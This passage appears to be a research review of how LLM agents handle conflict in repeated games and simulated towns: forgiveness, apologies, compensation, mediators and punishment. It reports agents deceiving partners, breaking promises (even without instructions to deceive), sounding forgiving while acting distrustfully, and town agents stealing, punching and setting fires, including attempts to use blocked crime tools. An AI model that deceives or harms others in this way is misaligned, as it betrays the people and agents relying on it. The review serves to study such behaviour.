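Only Llama ever forgave an exploiter immediately. Claude always cooperated after exploiting the other player, which looks contrite, but two copies of Claude would still take turns defecting, as tit-for-tat players do. Two copies of GPT-5 would return to cooperation sooner because the offender often defects a second time. Both players then defect in the same round, and after that both cooperate.

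Pal and colleagues also had the models play each other for ten rounds, but these games did not test forgiveness because no model defected before the final round. In that round, only GPT-5 defected, knowing the game was about to end.

### Talking after an accidental defection

An agent that defects by accident could tell the other player so. *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested whether messages help when each move has a 10 per cent chance of flipping. All the agents ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, and played 30 rounds with the usual payoffs. Neutral agents aimed only to maximise their payoff, benevolent agents were told not to deceive or exploit anyone, and deceptive agents were told to mislead. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without.

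After a round of mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.14) when they couldn't talk and 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27) when they could. Tirapongprasert and colleagues compared the agents' play with a library of known strategies by replaying each game and counting how often each strategy would have made the agent's intended move. Silent neutral agents most resembled harsh versions of tit-for-tat, including one that answers each defection with two. Neutral agents that could talk were closer to forgiving versions. Deceptive agents played much like a program that always defects, whether or not they could talk.

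Neutral agents broke a promise to cooperate or passed off a deliberate defection as an accident 1.1 per cent of the time, and benevolent agents never did. Deceptive agents broke 84 per cent of their promises. They promised cooperation in 89 per cent of the rounds in which they defected and 75 per cent of those in which they cooperated, so they were more likely to defect when they had promised to cooperate than when they had not.

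Even with honest messages, the neutral agents did not do especially well. They averaged 2.33 points per round against each other, apparently in the games with messages. Over 30 rounds with the same rate of mistakes, two strict tit-for-tat players would average about 2.37, and two players who forgive a third of defections would average about 2.75.

It's also unclear how often the agents were explaining accidents. Their game history listed the moves as played, and the prompt for writing a message told the agent that it had "already decided" on its move, so an agent may not have known that its move had been flipped. Before one return to cooperation, an agent wrote "I'm playing Defect this round, but I hope we can both cooperate moving forward", which doesn't describe an accident. The messages may have helped mainly by announcing what the agent would do next.

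Some of the benefit of messages may come from making small models less erratic rather than more forgiving. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small models exchange one sentence before each round of the prisoner's dilemma and three other games. Agents changed their move between rounds 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Without messages, two of the models switched in nearly every round, even in a game where one option was always better. Both players often switched together, which tit-for-tat retaliation can't produce.

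### What happens after an apology

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested four newer models. The researchers set the outcome of the previous round so every model faced the same situations. Two agents running on the same model then decided separately whether to apologise. After reading each other's messages, they chose their next moves. In most runs, the agents also received an invented account of one earlier round, including who had apologised then.

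The scores were penalties, so lower was better. An agent that exploited the other got 0 and its victim got 10. The other penalties varied:

| Version | Each agent's penalty if both cooperate | Each agent's penalty if both defect |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2 | 6 |
| Mild | 2 | 8 |
| Harsh | 5 | 8 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely when they had cooperated. Claude Opus 4.8 was less consistent and sometimes apologised after both agents had cooperated, though only in the harsh version. When Mistral Large 3 had no information about an earlier round, it apologised every time one agent had exploited the other, even when it was the one exploited.

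The next table shows how often each agent cooperated after an apology, in per cent, across all three versions. "Offender" means the agent that had defected alone and then apologised.

| Model | Offender, after exploiting the other | Victim | Apologiser, after mutual defection | Other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
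| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents nearly always returned to cooperation after both sides defected. They did so less reliably when only one side defected, because the victim often retaliated even though the offender usually cooperated. If victims responded the same way to every later one-sided defection, each defection would provoke an average of 0.34 retaliations for GPT-5.5 and 0.54 for Gemini (the branching number), so disputes would die out quickly. For Mistral the average would be 0.79, and its offenders also defected again 52 per cent of the time.

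These results don't show that the apologies caused the cooperation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that there are almost no cases without an apology to compare. When Claude exploited the other agent without apologising, it cooperated 41 per cent of the time in the next round and its victim 46 per cent, well below the rates with an apology. But Claude chose when to apologise, and it may have done so mostly when it was going to cooperate anyway. After mutual defection, Mistral, by contrast, cooperated less often when it had apologised (49 per cent of the time) than when it had not (94 per cent).

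Claude also apologised less when its earlier apology had gone unanswered. After exploiting the other agent, it apologised in about 70 per cent of cases if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but in 23 per cent if only Claude had. In a longer feud, this could cause apologies to gradually stop.

In some apologies, the agents proposed the wrong move. Defection was labelled Option A and cooperation Option B, and the agents sometimes mixed them up. After a round of mutual cooperation, Claude apologised and suggested "cooperating with mutual OptionA", which meant both should defect. In the second experiment, described below, Claude apologised 13 times after it cooperated, and each time both agents defected in the next round.

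### Does compensation help?

In their second experiment, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an agent that apologised take over some of the other agent's penalty points. Each model faced 30 cases in which it had exploited the other agent. The table shows how often the model offered this compensation and what happened afterwards.

| Model | Offered compensation | Average points | Offender cooperated | Victim cooperated | Both cooperated |
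|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation can work. Its offenders cooperated in all 30 cases, whether or not they had paid. The victims cooperated in all eight cases with compensation but in only four of the 22 without it. Gemini's payments averaged five points, half the 10-point penalty, and one of its agents explained that it was "sharing the penalty equally". However, the agents again decided when to pay, so the paid and unpaid cases may have differed in other ways.

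For Claude, both agents cooperated in 21 per cent of cases with compensation and in 56 per cent of cases without it. Mistral gave compensation every time, but its victims almost never forgave. It was also the only model that gave compensation after both agents had defected. It offered two points on average, and both agents then cooperated in eight of 30 cases.

The payoffs hardly affected how often each model offered compensation, but they did affect whether it cooperated afterwards. GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated after nearly all their apologies in all three versions. Claude cooperated after far fewer of its apologies in the harsh version than in the other two, and Mistral, which cooperated least overall, also had its lowest rate in the harsh version. Defecting against a cooperative partner saves five points in that version and only two in the others. Two agents who take turns exploiting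 each other also average five points each in the harsh version, the same as if they always cooperated, so they have less reason to end a feud.

Ufeoshi and colleagues recorded only one move after each apology and always paired a model with itself. The results don't show whether the peace would last, or whether a GPT-5.5 agent would forgive a Mistral agent that paid and then defected again.

### One betrayal followed by a concession

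Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, followed a single dispute between two Gemini Pro agents over several rounds. The agents played firms that each choose how much to produce, and the more they produce in total, the less they earn per unit. By round 5, both had settled on 3.75 units, the amount that maximises their combined profit. The researchers then raised one firm's output to 5.625, the most profitable amount for it if the other stayed at 3.75. The other firm retaliated by producing 5 units for one round. When the researchers cut the offender's output to 2.5, the other firm went back to 3.75.

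Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, but it worked more like compensation, because the offender did not choose it and sent no message. According to the paper's profit formula, the betrayal lowered the victim's profit from 28.1 to 21.1. The cut then raised it to 32.8 for one round, 4.7 above the original level, which made up for two thirds of the loss.

Yao and colleagues report only one sequence of moves. They report no comparison in which the offender simply returned to 3.75, so the concession may have been unnecessary. The prompt may also have produced the result. In a related game, they told agents to match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploited them. If the prompt for this game included similar advice, the victim was following instructions. The timing is also unclear, because the firms are supposed to choose simultaneously, but the paper puts the victim's punishment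 in the same round as the betrayal.

### When forgiveness pays

Forgiveness makes sense if the harm was probably accidental. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies learning programs that estimate what the other player meant to do. If a fraction ε of moves are mistakes, the victim should consider a single defection more likely accidental than deliberate only if it was already more than 1 − ε certain that the other player would try to cooperate. That threshold is 90 per cent when the error rate is 10 per cent, and rises to 99 per cent when the error rate is 1 per cent, because accidents are then a less likely explanation.

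Repeated defections soon make an accident unlikely. Suppose the victim is 95 per cent sure that its partner always tries to cooperate, and sees a 5 per cent chance that the partner always tries to defect. If partners do the opposite of what they intend 10 per cent of the time, one defection lowers the victim's confidence to 68 per cent and a second in a row lowers it to 19 per cent. Forgiving the first defection is reasonable, but after the second the victim should probably stop assuming that the defections are accidents.

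Tit-for-tat quickly rewards forgiveness, and in Mahadew and Shock's simulations, programs that estimated intentions did better against it than programs that considered only the moves. Two programs that estimated intentions cooperated well with each other at an error rate of 5 per cent, but cooperation collapsed between 10 and 15 per cent because each began to classify the other's retaliation as real hostility.

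Forgiveness doesn't work against an agent that always defects, and messages can help a deceptive agent exploit the others. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also ran a game in which four agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stops them growing. With one deceptive agent and three benevolent ones, letting everyone talk raised the deceptive agent's earnings from 3.76 to 7.13 apples per round and lowered the benevolent agents' average from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested, while the others cleaned more. In the two-player game, a victim could refuse to cooperate with the liar, but here a victim that stopped cleaning would harm the whole group.

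Newer models also break promises, even without instructions to deceive. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents played games in groups of five. Each made a private plan, announced a move and then chose one. In a game where diners split the bill equally, GPT-5.2 broke its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time, and it had nearly always planned to do so. Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of this game but only 6 per cent in the second, so an agent's early record may not predict what it does later. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke their announcements just as often as GPT-5.2, but this saved everyone money because they announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones.

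A victim should therefore give more weight to what an offender does next than to its apology. The victim could forgive one defection, cooperate once more, and stop cooperating if the offender defects again. This would end most accidental disputes and limit the victim's losses, but it would fail if the offender also insisted on seeing cooperation first.

### Can a prompt make agents forgive?

A search found no study that told agents in a simulated town to forgive one another. In repeated games, adding one sentence to the prompt can stop retaliation. When Pal and colleagues added "Be a saint", four of the five models cooperated every time, even after being exploited. That goes beyond forgiveness, since anyone could exploit such an agent indefinitely. Adding "Think about fair outcomes" mostly produced behavior closer to Claude's default, with some reluctance to cooperate right after being exploited.

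General instructions to be kind may be less effective. The benevolent agents in the study by Tirapongprasert and colleagues intended to cooperate in only 28 per cent of rounds without messages and 33 per cent of rounds with them, though some of their opponents were deceptive.

An agent can also sound forgiving without acting that way. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) found a pattern of internal activity that separated forgiving from unforgiving answers in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, and strengthened that pattern while the model played games. Another model rated the resulting answers as more forgiving, but the change also made Qwen entrust less money to a partner that had betrayed it. Its explanations described small payments, around $30 out of $100, as a careful way to rebuild trust. A town experiment would therefore have to count punches and thefts as well as conciliatory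 messages.

Forgiveness may also be riskier in a town than in these games, because a victim that loses its credits or its home may not be able to recharge. In the mixed town of Emergence World, neither Kade's long restraint nor its eventual retaliation stopped Flora's fires.

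## Can a mediator settle disputes between agents?

When the two sides of a quarrel can't settle it through apology or forgiveness, a third party could step in as a mediator. The term has two meanings. In game theory, a mediator chooses the moves of players who delegate to it. In dispute resolution, a mediator talks to both sides and helps them look for an agreement, without making decisions for them.

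### Delegating a move

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player can also delegate its move to a mediator that follows a publicly known rule. The mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects | Second player delegates |
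|---|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| First player delegates | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating never scores less than defecting, and it scores more if the other player also delegates. A player therefore has to trust only the mediator, not the other player. Both players may still defect, because a player who expects the other to defect earns 1 point either way and has no reason to switch to delegating.

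The threat to defect is essential. If the mediator cooperated even when only one player delegated, that player would get 0 against a defector, and the defector would get 3 instead of the 2 it could earn by delegating.

The same problem arises in larger groups. In the three-player public goods game described earlier, each player ends up with 1.5 points if all three delegate and the mediator contributes for them. If one player does not delegate and the mediator still contributes for the other two, the outsider gets 2 points and they get 1 each. If the mediator withholds their contributions instead, everyone gets 1, so the outsider gains nothing by staying out and the delegators are no worse off.

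In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators alongside agents that learned by trial and error. When they trained the mediator only to maximise total rewards, agents sometimes refused to join, in some cases to exploit those that had. Adding constraints that made joining worthwhile for each agent solved the problem.

### Mediators designed by language models

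In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) were the first to test this kind of mediator with language models. They used the four types of game from Liu and colleagues' memory experiments and six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told every agent to maximise its own points.

Each agent first proposed a mediator by stating which move the mediator should play for each possible number of delegators. The agents then voted for all the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most votes took effect, and each agent decided whether to delegate to that mediator.

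Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation with three alternatives. Under repetition, agents kept the same partner and saw the last three rounds. Under reputation, they changed partners and saw each new partner's record. In one version, they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. Under contracts, agents could agree to binding payments that depended on their moves.

The table shows the percentage of the possible gain from cooperation that the agents achieved. Zero is the score they would get if everyone defected, and 100 is the score if everyone cooperated. The figures for individual games are calculated from the average scores that Tewolde and colleagues report. For the last column, they simulated a population in which higher-scoring models became more common.

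| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 | 2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 | 99 |
| Reputation, partner's record | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, longer record | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 | 100 |
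| Contracts | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 | 100 |

Mediation worked better than repetition in every game except the trust game. Most of the advantage of contracts over mediation came from the public goods game, where one player's refusal to delegate can spoil the outcome for all three. If each agent independently delegates 80 per cent of the time, everyone delegates 64 per cent of the time in a group of two, 51 per cent in a group of three, and 11 per cent in a group of ten. A mediator that requires everyone to join would therefore work poorly in a town of agents.

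The weaker models often failed to delegate. GPT-4o achieved only 24 per cent of the possible gain under mediation, compared with 76 to 87 per cent for Claude, GPT-5.2 and the two versions of Gemini. In some games GPT-4o identified the best move but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". The perfect score after selection is partly due to such models disappearing, so it doesn't show that the mediator persuaded unwilling agents.

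In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80 to 89 per cent of the proposed mediators gave agents no reason to refuse to delegate if the other side did. But each mediated game lasted only one round, so the agents had no earlier harm to retaliate for.

### Mediators that only talk

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the other kind of mediator in 40 scenarios based on real disputes, five from each of eight fields such as healthcare, business and international relations. In one scenario, a hospital operator and a regulator argue over a closure. Each party had private priorities and a fallback if talks failed. DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the disputants. The talks ended when the parties agreed, a party walked out, or the talks reached 100 turns.

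The mediator could read the background and the conversation, but not the parties' private goals. It decided after every turn whether to speak. Yun and colleagues ran each dispute in 15 versions, which varied the parties' negotiating styles, emotional reactivity and cultural backgrounds, as well as the number of parties and the length of the history.

DeepSeek-V3.2 also rated agreement on each topic, and Yun and colleagues converted the average rating to a scale from 0 to 1. Their main measure, consensus gain, is

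100 × (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

If agreement rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the gain is 33, because the mediator has closed a third of the gap to full agreement. Timeliness measures how quickly the mediator speaks after agreement drops, and effectiveness measures how much of the remaining gap closes in the five turns after it speaks.

| Mediator | Consensus gain | Effectiveness | Timeliness | Share of turns followed by an intervention |
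|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.4 | 24.6 | 79.9 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 33.0 | 24.6 | 80.9 | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.9 | 23.1 | 75.8 | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.7 | 24.6 | 76.4 | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 21.0 | 18.1 | 79.0 | 16.4% |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 20.4 | 19.2 | 72.0 | 14.6% |
| Solar Pro 3 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 84.6 | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 15.7 | 19.7 | 84.6 | 31.1% |

The best mediator closed only about a third of the gap. The two mediators that spoke most often and responded fastest had the lowest gains. Early interventions helped most when the parties were competitive or emotional, while later ones, such as summaries, worked better in disputes with three parties or a long history.

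Some mediators made disputes worse. Qwen3-30B had an average gain of −7.9 in disputes over purchases and similar transactions, although these were the easiest for the other mediators. Qwen3-235B's gain was about 56 in the standard version but fell by more than 60 points both when the parties were competitive and when they were accommodating, which implies that the parties ended up further apart than they would have without the mediator.

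The formula can exaggerate such failures. If accommodating parties reach 0.9 on their own and 0.8 with a mediator, the gain is −100. The results for the standard version may also be too favourable, because Yun and colleagues kept only disputes that had failed three times without a mediator. If they reused those failed runs for comparison, part of the improvement could be due to chance.

The rating method seems fairly reliable. Its scores correlated at 0.82 with those of trained human raters, compared with 0.37 for the method from *ProMediate* (2025), an earlier test that rated every topic after every turn.

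### What a mediator says and what counts as success

The mediator has a more active role in Chen, Li and colleagues' *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025). Their simulation, AgentMediation, uses 330 real civil disputes from China. The parties state their claims, and the mediator receives the established facts, proposes a solution and cites laws that support it. After up to five rounds of bargaining, the mediator presents a final version, and mediation succeeds if every party accepts it.

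The parties accepted in 82 per cent of cases when they had no assigned negotiating style. This fell to 29 per cent when one party was told to compete and 11 per cent when all were. Chen and colleagues also rewrote the disputes to add particular causes. Among these, success was lowest, at 36 per cent, for misconduct such as deception, which is probably the closest to the thefts and attacks in the towns. However, the paper's main comparisons all involve a mediator, so they don't show how many disputes the parties would have settled without one.

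Parties can also accept a solution that leaves them dissatisfied. When all parties were told to put the others' interests first, they accepted 97 per cent of the solutions, but their average satisfaction was only 53 out of 100. In a feud, an agent that accepts a solution it dislikes might resume the conflict later.

Li, Alnaibari and colleagues (2025), in *From Moderation to Mediation*, studied 737 hostile Reddit threads. They divided the mediator's work into judgment (identifying unfair claims and emotional triggers) and steering (writing a message that acknowledges people's concerns and returns them to the actual disagreement). Another model scored the results from 1 to 10 against criteria written for each thread. All 12 models had similar average scores, between 7.8 and 8.4.

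A message can score well without calming anyone, so Li and colleagues had a model simulate the users' replies. They report that mediation reduced toxicity, but readers can't check this because their table gives toxicity only for the mediated conversations. The models' messages were longer and harder to read than those by human mediators, and contained fewer questions.

Some evidence comes from disputes between people and an AI. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), people played sellers in a dispute with an AI buyer over a refund and negative reviews. The AI mediator, which used two versions of GPT-5, reduced negative emotion more than inexperienced human mediators did. It also suggested more trades, such as a refund in return for removing a bad review. The evidence that it produced better deals was weaker. Both kinds of mediator could see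 each side's priorities, which makes good trades easier to find.

### Could a mediator calm a town?

A brief search found no study that put a peacemaking mediator into a long-running simulated town. Emergence World had a "conflict mediator", but its instructions were to provoke conflict. The town that Abdurahman and colleagues built would suit such a study, because they can create hostility between two groups and repeat each condition. Adding a mediator to half of the runs would show whether it reduces later hostile acts.

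A mediator could help even if its effect were modest. In the earlier ten-agent town example, the branching number *b* was about 1.07. A mediator that prevented one in ten of the further hostile acts would lower *b* to 0.96. A first hostile act would then lead to 25 acts on average, instead of starting a chain that could keep growing.

The existing tests provide little evidence about whether a mediator could achieve this. Their disputes end when the parties agree or give up, and nobody checks whether they keep the agreement. In most tests, the agents also play people with jobs, customers or legal claims. In a town, both sides would still have the injuries in memory after a settlement, and bystanders might continue the fight. A mediator that only talks would also have to act quickly, since Anchor returned Blackbox's punch within a minute.

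Delegation could work faster. Two feuding agents could hand control of their punching and stealing tools to a program that keeps the tools switched off as long as both delegate. But the program would also have to respond somehow if one agent refuses to delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a program defects against the agent that refuses, which in a town could mean robbing or attacking that agent on the other's behalf. Binding penalties, covered in the next section, are an alternative.

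### Biased and mistaken mediators

None of these studies tested a deliberately biased mediator. If a delegation mediator's rule is public, agents can protect themselves against a biased one. Suppose the rule is to defect for the first player and cooperate for the second when both delegate. The second player would get 0, but it can see this in advance and defect instead, which guarantees it at least 1 point. If the rule were secret, the second player might find out only after losing.

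Bias is harder to detect in a mediator that talks. It could present one side's retaliation as the original attack, or press only one side to make concessions. If it blamed the victim in front of the whole town, the victim could lose its reputation with everyone. An honest mediator could do the same damage by misunderstanding who started the fight.

Agents may not notice a mediator's errors. In Chen and colleagues' standard set-up, the mediator cited only 30 per cent of the laws that human experts had considered relevant, yet the parties accepted 82 per cent of its solutions. Adding a legal search tool raised the share of relevant laws cited to just 36 per cent.

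## Do rules and punishment hold conflict down?

A mediator can help only agents that agree to use one. A group can also punish harmful acts or make them impossible. Most experiments on punishment use a public goods game. Players see what everyone contributed and can then give up tokens to reduce someone's earnings, usually one token for every three they take away.

In a common version, each of four players gets 20 tokens per round, and every token in the shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player. A player gains 0.6 tokens by keeping a token instead of contributing it, so keeping all 20 gains 12. The other three players can cancel this gain by spending a total of four tokens on punishment, and a fifth token turns it into a loss.

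But punishment also harms another player's resources, so it is itself a hostile act and can provoke others. Suppose punishments raise the branching number *b* from 0.5 to 0.75. Each first strike then leads to an average total of four hostile acts instead of two. The threat of punishment would have to prevent more than half of all first strikes to reduce the overall number of hostile acts.

### When the punished player strikes back

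Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2012), in *I Dare You to Punish Me*, studied this with 96 students in groups of four. Each public goods round was followed by five rounds of punishment, and everyone could see who had punished whom. The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one student punished another, was punished in return, and then punished that student again.

The study found 71 vendettas among its student participants. When a contributor punished someone who had contributed nothing, a vendetta followed 23 per cent of the time. This rose to about 50 per cent when the punishment was undeserved or ambiguous, for example when one contributor punished another. Nearly half of the vendettas ended only because the punishment rounds ran out. Some students waited to take revenge until the last round, when nobody could respond.

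Cooperation rose from 48 to 72 per cent over the three periods of the experiment, but every group could punish, so there was no group without punishment for comparison and the rise may have had another cause. *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008) found that cooperators punished free riders less when the free riders could punish them back. Cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups without punishment. Andrighetto et al. found no such damage when players could communicate.

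Some people punish cooperators even without provocation. *Punishment as a Means of Competition* considers two motives for this: free riders may want revenge on those who punished them, or players may want to get ahead of their rivals. A player who spends one token to take three from a rival improves their relative position, whatever the rival did.

### Language models with the power to punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran the four-player game for ten rounds with six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of models. The table gives the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens. The targeting figure is the extra punishment an agent received for each additional token it contributed, so a positive number means agents mostly punished cooperators. The last column is the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round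 and the punishment it handed out in the next.

| Model size (parameters) | Without punishment | With punishment | Targeting | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | 0.04 |

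Punishment lowered contributions slightly at every model size, whereas in the human experiments Teo uses for comparison, it raised them by about 12 tokens. Three of the models mainly punished high contributors, and only the largest clearly punished low ones. Teo treats the results on who was punished as tentative because they changed with the prompt's wording.

The agents did not retaliate against punishment, but they had little opportunity to. Punishers were anonymous, so a punished agent could not know whom to punish in return. Teo writes that the paper's appendix reproduces every prompt exactly. The prompt for punishing lists only the current round's contributions, and the prompts for contributing don't mention punishment. If these prompts are complete, the agents had no warning that a low contribution could lead to punishment and no record of an earlier punishment to avenge.

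Punishment can also use up what a group gains from cooperating. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), four different models played a similar game. One-word messages raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but average earnings fell from 184 to 128 tokens. Each contributed token added 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so the fall must have come from greater losses to punishment. When the researchers raised the return on contributions from 1.6 to 4 times the amount paid in, agents that could send messages always contributed, and earnings rose.

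### One agent in charge

If only one agent can punish, the agents it punishes can't punish it back. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five in which only a manager could punish. Each round, the manager could spend ten tokens on rewards and ten on punishment, which was enough to make withholding unprofitable for two agents at a time.

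Grok 3 agents contributed something in 16 per cent of their decisions without a manager and in all of them with one. For Qwen Plus agents, the share rose from 0 to between 56 and 76 per cent, depending on how the group chose its manager. But the groups with a manager could also talk, and talking without a manager raised the share to 95 per cent for Grok and 62 per cent for Qwen.

Groups that mixed five different models allow a fairer comparison, because their agents could talk to each other whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, their cooperation rate was at least 99 per cent. Without one, it was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen and almost the same in the one that did not. Enforcement seems to have mattered most when a group contained an agent that would otherwise free-ride.

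In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) let a ruler emerge from the conflict between agents. They based the experiment on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's argument that people escape a war of all against all by submitting to a sovereign. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, each started with 10 units of land and 2 of food. Each day they ate one unit of food and could farm, trade, donate or rob.

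The victim of a robbery could resist or concede. If it resisted, the stronger agent was more likely to win. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate. The robber could take the subordinate's food or land at will and was supposed to protect it from others in return.

In one typical run, at first robberies made up more than 60 per cent of all actions. By day 21, every agent had submitted to the same ruler, either directly or through a superior. The table shows how the agents' behaviour changed at that point, averaged over 85 runs.

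| Share of all actions | Before a single ruler | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robberies | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robberies that the victim resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Trade offers | 13.2% | 22.8% |

The researchers designed the institution, and its rules produced part of this result. Subordinates could not resist their superior, and when a superior conceded to someone stronger, all its subordinates went with it. Groups could therefore merge but never split. The agents did choose when to concede.

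Hunger doesn't explain the early robberies. An agent with 10 units of land harvested an average of 5 units of food when it farmed, five times its daily need. Agents with longer memories submitted to a ruler sooner, whereas in the repeated games long histories often reduced cooperation. Dai and colleagues attribute the faster submission to agents remembering the consequences of lost fights.

### Rules that agents write themselves

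Agents could also agree on punishments without a ruler, but they seem reluctant to. In Rehm's fishery, where agents could write penalties into law, they often proposed exile but rarely voted for it.

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules agents wrote with rules that a search program found by trial and error before the game. Six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B played a public goods game, gathered resources on a grid or traded with one another. In the version with deliberation, they could propose rules every ten turns and adopt them by majority vote.

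In 30 runs with deliberation, the agents never proposed punishing one another. Niranjani and colleagues say the agents proposed no punishment at all, but their examples of the agents' rules include a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. Only the public goods game had a tool for punishing other players, so the agents had an obvious opportunity in just ten of the runs.

Under the search program's rules for that game, agents were supposed to contribute all ten of their tokens and spend one token punishing anyone who gave less. On a scale that combines productivity, survival and harm, groups with these rules averaged 0.472, compared with 0.376 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.336 for groups with none. The researchers did not test the instruction to contribute without the punishment, so the instruction alone may account for most of the improvement.

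The search program's fixed rules did badly when the game changed. In one variation, the pot shrank by a quarter instead of growing by half, so every contribution wasted tokens. The rules still required agents to contribute and to punish those who refused. Groups under these rules scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.513 for groups with no rules.

### Rebuilding the Grok town

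In the original Grok town, a police report had no consequences. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt the town in *Guardrails Between Agents* to test what enforcement would change. They did not have the original software, so they worked from the published prompts, character profiles, constitution and logs.

Their version, CoordX World, had the same ten characters but only 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. All the agents used a newer Grok model without reasoning, because xAI had retired the original one. Two of the three researchers designed the CoordX protocol they were testing, and all three designed its rule system. To limit the bias this could cause, they registered their plans for each of four studies in advance and reported all 79 main runs.

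The rebuild is weak evidence that the original town's violence would happen again. In the first study, the three runs without enforcement had 33, 4 and 0 crimes, and the two with the fewest crimes lost more than half their agents. The researchers then increased the rewards for crime until pilot runs had at least ten crimes a day. They also made hugs, kisses and flirting less rewarding than crime.

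The protocol records every action as a signed entry, so other agents can later prove who did what. It can also check an action against a rule before the action takes effect. Signing alone made no clear difference to crime.

When the software blocked all four crime tools (punching, intimidation, theft and arson), no crimes occurred in any of the eight runs in the first two studies. This follows from the design, since blocked attempts had no effect. The agents still tried to use these tools 124 times. One of the eight towns collapsed anyway because its agents ran out of energy.

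### Punishment after the fact

The second and third studies compared blocking with punishment. Agents could report a crime, and if the report was proven, the offender lost Influence, which determined its earnings from work. In one version, proof depended on witnesses, and the software accepted reports at rates taken from Australian police statistics. In the other, the signed record proved every accurate report. Each row of the table totals five runs.

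| Study and version | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no enforcement | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Second, witnesses | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Second, signed record | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Second, crimes blocked | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third, witnesses | 126 | 28 | 50 | 21 |
| Third, signed record | 107 | 11 | 39 | 36 |

In the second study, towns with punishment had more crime than towns without it, but the whole increase came from one agent, Anchor, which was prompted to provoke physical confrontations. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes in towns with punishment. Punishment may have deterred them, but they also read about it in their prompts, and that alone could have had this effect.

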